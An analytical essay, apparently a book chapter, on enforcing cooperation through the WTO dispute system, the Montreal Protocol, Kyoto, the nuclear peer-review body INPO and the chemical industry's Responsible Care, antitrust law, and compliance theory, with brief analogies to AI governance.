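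The American argument is most persuasive on the difficulty of correcting a mistake. If an American court misreads a statute, Congress can amend the statute. WTO members can reject a ruling only if the winner consents, they need a three-quarters majority to adopt their own interpretation of a treaty, and they have agreed on very few new rules since 1995. A wrong ruling could therefore last indefinitely. USTR concludes that Americans would be living under rules that Congress never approved, made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva". Hillman, who had reason to resent the American campaign, agreed in part, arguing in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of the courts had contributed to a lack of balance in the WTO.

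Defenders of the court reply that negotiators left many clauses vague because they could not agree, so the judges had to choose a meaning. As Hart and Murrill report, defenders also point to the court's limited resources, and all the living former judges wrote in 2016 that a member's disagreement with a ruling does not show that the court exceeded its mandate. A blunter response, *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), calls the American report "sophomoric" and notes that the United States has lost more cases than any other member. That count proves little about either side, because the United States also takes part in more cases than almost any other member.

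The treaty's text supports the 90-day complaint, and the zeroing complaint is at least arguable. But the treaty also requires members to fill vacancies "as they arise", and nothing in it lets a member block the appointment of judges to obtain reforms. The block also affects far more than the disputed rulings, because it protects any losing government that appeals, including one that has lost to the United States.

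### Appeals into the void

The treaty still lets a losing party appeal, and a panel's report cannot become binding until the appeal is complete, which cannot happen while the court has no judges. In December 2022 Indonesia appealed a ruling against its ban on exporting nickel ore, which the EU had challenged. The next month the United States appealed rulings against the steel and aluminium tariffs that President Trump had imposed in 2018. The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian.

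In the repeated game, an appeal into the void delays authorised retaliation indefinitely, so no value of *d* can sustain the pact. Governments can still retaliate without authorisation, and in 2021 the EU gave itself the power to do so against a WTO member that appeals into the void and refuses arbitration. But the WTO's founders wanted to stop governments from judging their own cases, and a government that does so may overstate its losses and provoke further retaliation.

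The organisation's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system is not functioning, though she concedes that an appealed judgment "goes into the void" (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)). In two years members brought 22 new disputes, accepted panel reports in five without an appeal and resolved eight others themselves, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But they use the system much less than they did. They filed nearly 600 complaints in its first twenty-five years, or about 24 a year, and only 55 from the paralysis to October 2026, or about eight a year. The loss of an enforceable ruling is a more likely explanation than some governments having less to complain about, especially as American tariffs rose sharply in those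 years.

Brazil is now testing what remains of the WTO's dispute system. At the November 2026 meeting, it asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on most Brazilian goods. The United States blocked this first request but cannot block a second. If it loses the case, however, it can appeal to a court that no longer functions.

### The substitute

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement under a WTO clause that lets governments agree to arbitrate. In disputes with each other, members promise not to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear the appeal instead, and their award can be enforced in the same way as an ordinary WTO ruling, including through authorised retaliation.

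Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU and its 27 member states make up 28 of them. Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Mexico also belong. The United States and Indonesia do not, though Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join.

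By March 2026 the arrangement had decided two appeals. In 2022 arbitrators largely upheld findings against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from three EU countries. In 2025 they ruled against China, whose courts had forbidden some patent owners to sue in other countries. Two appeals in six years is few, but a government that has promised not to block a ruling by appealing to the defunct court may settle or comply without an appeal. Governments outside the arrangement can also use it as a model. The EU and Indonesia agreed on a procedure with appeal arbitration for their dispute over palm oil, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. However, the arrangement binds only governments that are willing to accept losing a case, and the member that disabled the court has not joined.

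Reform of the original system has stalled. In 2022 ministers set a 2024 deadline for restoring it, which they missed. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 made no meaningful progress on reform, and the next one is due in 2028. In September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026). In October they discussed making panel reports final, which would prevent appeals into the void by abolishing appeals altogether, but would also leave panels' mistakes uncorrected.

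### Hidden vetoes

The WTO's founders removed the veto from almost every step of a case but left it in the appointment of appeal judges:

| Decision | What happens if governments cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Set up a panel | The panel goes ahead |
| Choose the panel's members | The Director-General chooses them |
| Accept a ruling | The ruling binds |
| Allow retaliation | The winner may retaliate |
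| Appoint an appeal judge | The seat stays empty |

As with the expert panel on the Iran sanctions, a state that could not block a decision could still stop the people who had to make it or carry it out from doing their work.

A court can survive a rule of unanimous appointment. EU governments also appoint the judges of the Court of Justice by common accord, but a judge there stays in office until a successor arrives, so a government that blocks an appointment only prolongs the sitting judge's term. However, a government can then keep a judge it likes by opposing every replacement. Letting a neutral official fill a seat after a deadline, as the Director-General does for panels, avoids that problem but gives the official considerable power over the court.

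A court's quorum determines how quickly vacancies shut it down. If a single judge had been allowed to hear appeals, the WTO's appeal court would have lasted almost another year. A member can also put pressure on a court through its budget. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's 2020 budget until the other members accepted a tight limit on spending for the Appellate Body. The rules allowed two thirds of the members to adopt a budget without American consent, but by custom they decide by consensus.

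The other members may also have the votes to settle the appointments dispute. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, has urged them to adopt a binding interpretation of the duty to fill vacancies. That would take three quarters of the members, or 125, and 132 already support filling the seats. They have never tried to adopt one. Outvoting the United States is harder than supporting a request it will refuse. A vote would also weaken the consensus rule that protects each member in other disputes, and it might drive the United States out of the organisation.

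## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind even states that voted against them. States that stay out of the treaty face trade restrictions. Members of the World Trade Organization can also make decisions by vote, but they have never used their votes to overrule the United States on the appointment of judges.

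Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy this ozone. In 1987, governments concluded the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* to control these chemicals. It began with 24 countries, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and the rest of the world was due to follow by 2010. CFCs are also greenhouse gases. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse-gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was meant to.

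### Tightening the limits without ratification

The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. The parties turned this into a complete phase-out through "adjustments", which change the schedule for chemicals that the treaty already controls. Under Article 2.9, they must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. That majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave large users more weight. An amendment replaced this test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, so neither group can impose a schedule on the other.

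An adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, under the rule quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that several adjustments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996. No state had to ratify them, because each had accepted the procedure when it joined. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that wants to block one knows that the others could outvote it.

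The parties can add a new chemical only by amendment, not by adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment requires cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. The United States could not join the amendment until the Senate consented in 2022. A state that dislikes an adjustment can leave the treaty on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but the other parties would then have to restrict trade with it.

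### The trade threat

UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Later clauses extended the bans to other chemicals and to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so rejecting an amendment restricts its trade in the chemicals the amendment covers. A non-party can be exempted from the bans if it meets the treaty's limits and supplies data to prove it. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* records that the parties considered this exemption for Colombia.

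Without trade restrictions, a country could keep using CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer. Factories could also move to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as leakage. The treaty limits leakage by capping each party's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Barrett argues that the trade bans also gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join.

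Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to join a treaty, and staying out saves a country 4 but costs it 1 for each party that stops trading with it. An outsider is better off by 1 staying out if three others have joined, but better off by 1 joining if five have. From then on, each new member raises the cost of staying out for the rest, until all ten have joined.

This leaves out the trade that a new party loses with countries still outside. Barrett included that loss in a 2016 model, which lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reproduce. If *z* other countries have already joined, a country that joins loses 4, plus 1 for each of the 9 − *z* countries still outside, while a country that stays out loses *z*. A country therefore gains by joining only if 2*z* is greater than 13, which means at least seven others must have joined already.

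| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, simple version | Gain from joining if a new party loses trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −13 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 |

In both versions, nobody wants to be the only one to join or the only one left outside. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a shared good such as a stable climate produces, at best, such a coordination game. A treaty of this kind needs a way to gain enough members that others want to join too. The Montreal Protocol did not take effect until at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so early joiners did not risk having to give up CFCs with only a handful of others.

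A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe because it also hurts the country making it. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because the parties wanted to prevent leakage anyway, and he notes that they never had to carry it out. Unlike the pact in the repeated game, the threat can work without much patience, because a country that stays out loses trade immediately. A proposal to restrict trade with places that lack certified AI oversight relies on similar reasoning.

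### Money, and help for parties that fall behind

India planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining the Montreal Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, but they would still have had to pay to fix a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. According to Barrett, donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

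Each party reports its own production and trade. If it misses a limit, a committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend the party's privileges under the treaty. A state can also report itself, as Russia did in 1995 when it said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties asked it to restrict its exports and made international aid depend on its progress. Russia protested, but donors then paid to close its CFC factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. For a government that lacked the money to comply, this probably worked better than a fine would have.

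### The secret production of CFC-11

The reporting system failed to reveal a large breach in the 2010s. Governments had reported close to zero production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2006. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from an average of 54,000 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, though changes in air circulation meant that the true increase might be as much as 50 per cent smaller.

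Old foam and equipment also leak CFC-11, but leaks alone could explain the figures only if the leakage rate had doubled in fifteen years, which Montzka and colleagues thought unlikely. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. The most likely explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

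Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to eastern mainland China, using frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions there were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase elsewhere, but many regions had too few measurements to rule one out. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile investigated on the ground and found widespread illegal use by Chinese foam makers, which it describes in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

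Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 below their 2014–2017 average. Much of the secretly made gas is probably still in foam and will leak out over decades.

Chinese authorities did most of the known enforcement. They inspected companies in 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal production sites and announced stricter controls. The inspectors found much less production than the air measurements implied, so they may have missed much of it, or the producers may have stopped before they arrived. Emissions of two related chemicals had begun to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018 and that the discovery may explain only part of the decline.

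The other parties pressed for action and began to expand atmospheric monitoring in key regions, Ray Weiss, one of the scientists involved, said in a statement published by the University of Bristol. They did not suspend China's privileges or cut off trade.

The trade bans could not have prevented this breach, because they deter governments from openly staying out of the treaty, but here companies inside a member state secretly broke its rules. It looks like involuntary defection, though air measurements can't show what local officials knew. Scientists took about five years to expose the breach, and in the repeated game a five-round delay raises the threshold for *d* to 0.87. They could at least expose it without China's permission, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, whereas nuclear inspectors have to be let into a bunker to count the uranium there.

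Other chemicals still cause concern. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFCs, each year. The treaty bans its use where it would escape into the air but allows factories to use it as a raw material for other chemicals. The treaty also allows this for some CFCs, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* suggests that unreported production is growing in that part of the industry. Legal production makes illegal production harder to detect, because measuring a gas in the air does not show why somebody made it.

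### Did the treaty do the work, or cheap substitutes?

A rival explanation is that the ozone layer was easy to protect. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* emphasises that scientists agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes were available, and the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries. For some influential states, acting alone was worthwhile. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion even if no other country took part. There were also few producers to persuade. The American company Du Pont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and Barrett acknowledges that the existing manufacturers were the best placed to sell the replacements.

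This explains why the United States wanted a treaty, but it is less convincing for India and China, which had growing demand for refrigerators and an established, cheap way to make them. Even in the 2010s, Chinese foam makers apparently went back to CFC-11 because it cost less than the alternatives, so substitutes were still not cheap for everyone. The trade bans and the fund better explain why such countries joined. Both date from around 1990, so their timing alone can't show which mattered more.

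Methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil, is a partial test of how much the treaty's design mattered, because the same treaty and trade restrictions applied but many farmers had no good substitute. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the parties granted exemptions for "critical" uses. The American exemption for that year was more than a third of what the country had used in 1991, and the United States received smaller exemptions for about a decade afterward. The treaty's design therefore seems to have done more to get countries to join than to get them to accept expensive cuts. They probably cut CFCs as far and as fast as they did in large part because the cuts cost little.

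### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–2012. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target, according to Barrett. As a penalty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period.

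Barrett pointed out in 2008 that this threat was not credible. Each country had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so an offender could demand a limit high enough to cancel the penalty, or miss the next target too and postpone the penalty again. The penalty was also not legally binding, because the parties had never adopted the necessary amendment. They could also bar an offender from trading emission permits, but this would change the price of permits and hurt some countries that had complied.

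Canada did not need any of these escapes because it could withdraw from Kyoto. It gave notice in December 2011 and ceased to be a party on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Its environment minister said complying would have cost about C$14 billion, and the government also complained that Kyoto did not limit emissions from the United States or China. Canada faced no trade restrictions for leaving Kyoto, whereas leaving the Montreal Protocol would have exposed it to trade bans. It stayed in the Montreal Protocol, though doing so also cost far less than meeting its Kyoto target would have.

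Adding trade bans to a climate treaty would be difficult. The Montreal negotiators considered banning trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea after experts found it impracticable. A customs laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but two identical steel beams may have caused very different emissions depending on how their makers generated electricity. Barrett also warns that more severe threats are usually less believable, and that countries that consider a treaty unfair may retaliate with tariffs.

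## Company associations in nuclear power and chemicals

Companies that form an association can't tax or imprison each other, and a member can usually resign at any time. American nuclear utilities have nevertheless inspected each other's plants since the early 1980s, and they lose money and standing if they do badly in an inspection. American chemical companies promised in 1989 to run cleaner and safer plants, but at first they assessed themselves. Their emissions fell no faster than those of companies that hadn't made the promise.

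### Inspectors from other utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, but that afterwards they saw the worst-run utility as a threat to all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, gives the same motive for founding INPO in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

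The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. An INPO team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks at the plant, and INPO then graded it from 1 (best) to 5.

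INPO keeps the grades from the public. Each November its president gathered the heads of the 26 utilities in a private room and showed them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Hamilton had expected shame to do little to restrain a group, but INPO shamed individual chief executives in front of their peers.

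Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry that covers damage to the plants themselves, also charges lower premiums to plants with good INPO grades. It requires a utility to belong to INPO or to show how it will get equivalent oversight. No utility had left INPO by 2011, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to consider cancelling the insurance of any that did.

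Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. After a review by senior executives, the industry gave INPO more authority.

### Peach Bottom

INPO spent more than two years trying to change the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, before the NRC shut it down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the dispute in a letter dated 11 January 1988, which the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, INPO inspectors warned the company's two top executives that performance was declining. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate then met both executives privately, and INPO sent a small team to check on progress. In October 1986 the grade improved to 4.

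On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. It had confirmed that sleeping in the control room was pervasive among operators and that shift supervisors knew about it, according to testimony by the NRC (1988). Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional, had told the NRC after complaining to the utility's management without success.

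The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission also says that a grade of 5, INPO's worst, triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. INPO had detected the decline 27 months before the NRC acted, but the grade did not make the company change.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a plan in August without properly consulting the panel. The plan concentrated on the plant and its operators, whereas INPO and the panel blamed head office. INPO told a committee of the company's board that the approach to management had not fundamentally changed, and in September it again gave the plant a rating of 5.

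In December the company resisted letting INPO see records of its internal investigation, until Pate insisted. Witnesses had described rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. In his letter, Pate complained that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

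Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Other utilities concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But much of that clout depended on the regulator, the NRC, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". The NRC could keep the plant closed until it accepted a recovery plan.

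It is hard to measure how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare against. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid to its thin steel lining. Greenpeace points out that INPO failed to prevent this near miss, but the NRC had also overlooked the damage.

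INPO seems to hold plants to a higher standard than the law requires. The NRC put 90 of the 95 US reactors in its top category for 2025 (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026). INPO put just under 70 per cent of its stations, some of them abroad, in the category for those that need least attention (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

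### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main association, made participation a condition of membership in 1989. By then few Americans distinguished one chemical company from another. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

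*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined what the members had promised and whether it reduced pollution. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as waste, accidents and transport. The codes required activities rather than specific results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so.

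King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Comparing total emissions would have been unfair to the members, because they were larger and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox instead estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

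Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, they found no statistically significant difference in how fast members and non-members improved, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

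King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. Membership may have shielded polluters from scrutiny, since outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. The programme might also have directed public attention to companies outside it. Another possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully report great progress even if it had not caused it.

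By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the programme's codes with a management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to be certified by outside auditors. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared members' plants with others in a sample of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

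Such results can miss a modest benefit, and they don't measure what the programme achieved before 2005. Still, outside audits were evidently not enough to produce a large improvement. A likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system but did not hold the company to an emissions limit.

The association's own figures can't settle the question. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2 per cent rise since the same year. Neither figure covers non-members.

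### What gave INPO its leverage

The two industries differed in several ways that affected how much pressure members could put on each other:

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for an accident | All reactor owners, if the damage is large | Mainly the company responsible |
| Members | All 26 utilities in 2011 | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies in the 1990s |
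| Competition in the 1980s | Little, because most were regional monopolies | Direct |
| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of the association's services and approval |
| Regulator | Could close a badly run plant | Enforced pollution law, but not the association's codes |

Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute. These contributions, which the NRC calls retrospective premiums, can now exceed $150 million per reactor. The limit in 1979 was only $5 million, so the utilities that founded INPO probably worried less about these payments than about another accident turning the public and the government against nuclear power.

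Sharing the cost of accidents weakens a careless company's reason to improve, but it gives the others a reason to intervene. Suppose an accident would cost 26 utilities $26 billion, divided equally, and one of them could reduce the yearly chance of causing it by one in a thousand for $2 million a year. The improvement would save that utility an average of $1 million a year, so the utility would not pay for it alone. The other 25 would together save $25 million a year. An insurance discount of slightly more than $1 million a year would change the utility's decision.

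The chemical companies shared a reputation, but their association could protect it by improving public relations as well as by reducing pollution. Jennifer Nash points out in a survey of trade association codes that firms outside an association still gain from much of its lobbying. A chemical company that the association expelled could keep operating and still receive many of these benefits.

The lack of competition may have mattered less than the other conditions. Since the late 1990s many American nuclear plants have sold power in competitive markets, and INPO still inspects them. Competition probably makes an association like INPO harder to start, because rivals are reluctant to show each other how they work. The oil spill commission thought this would be a problem for drilling companies, which use more varied technology than nuclear plants.

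The threat that the government would shut down a plant was real but unpredictable. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in the 1980s that the NRC had closed five operating plants in 25 years while letting others with similar problems keep running. In 2025 the president ordered the NRC to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and NRC staff have proposed more streamlined inspections in response. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that cooperation with the NRC had not changed.

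INPO's reach may also shrink as new companies enter the industry. It has had little contact with some reactor developers, especially those designing very small reactors. Some developers plan to operate under Department of Energy authorisation, and INPO has not settled its role in those cases. It is drafting confidentiality agreements for developers who fear giving away their designs.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

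An association that punished its members more severely could be challenged under competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement among rivals to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by whether they harm competition more than they help it.

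Safety alone is not a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court had also limited private enforcement in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), where dress manufacturers had fined members that broke the guild's rules and boycotted shops that sold copied designs. It held that this was illegal even if the copying was wrong.

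An agreement to delay a product is risky for similar reasons. In 1969 the US government sued the main American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Companies that delayed a dangerous product would have a better motive, but they would still be restricting what customers could buy. AI companies face the same difficulty if they pledge to slow down together. INPO largely avoids the problem because it asks utilities to run their plants better and leaves the authority to close them with the NRC.

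European competition law exempts a restrictive agreement if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and power stations would pollute less.

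American exemptions from antitrust law are narrower. Research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government face lower damages if a court finds that they broke the law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and protect participants from antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out those agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, which would bind even companies that never joined their association.

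## What studies of many treaties find about enforcement

The European Union can fine its members, but it also pays them subsidies and relies on their courts, so its record can't show how much the fines matter by themselves. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by comparing many treaties. Much of their work grew out of a 1990s dispute over whether states comply with treaties because they fear penalties.

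### Help or penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assumed that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They admitted that nobody can prove this by counting how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to measure compliance from that record. They made the assumption because a state need not join a treaty that doesn't suit it, and the officials who negotiate a treaty often have to run it afterwards. They also argued that ministries then follow the treaty as they follow other rules, because they lack the time to keep recalculating whether doing so is in the state's interest.

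Chayes and Chayes thought that when a state seems to break a treaty, the usual cause is unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to change an economy. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required certain radars to stand on the periphery of each country. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km from its border. Whether these complied was arguable, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built another at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 km from the nearest border, and even Chayes and Chayes treated that one as a clear breach. The Reagan administration judged its own tests of space-based missile defences by rules it kept secret from the Soviet Union.

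Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change what companies and individuals do. Any government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments test them. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Penalties don't provide any of these. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes them as saying that designing sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

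They also cited the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise serious doubt about whether to keep it. This could mean that governments are reliable, or that they seldom promise anything inconvenient. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, thought the second more likely. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that an orchestra with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than its rivals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music, just as governments can choose easier treaties. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would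 have done without it.

Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose two countries each agree to cut a harmful activity by *x*. Each country loses x² from its own cut and gains 10x from the other's, for a net gain of 10x − x² a round. A country that cheats avoids the loss of x² in that round, but if the other then suspends the pact, the cheating country loses 10x − x² in each round of suspension. With a cut of 1, a country gains 1 by cheating and loses 9 in each round of suspension. With a cut of 5, which is best for the two countries together, both figures are 25. The gain from cheating is 25 times as large as with a cut of 1, but the loss from each round of suspension is less than three times as large.

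Downs and colleagues worked out a similar model for two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, each of which values the next round 95 per cent as much as the present one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two rounds. Even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

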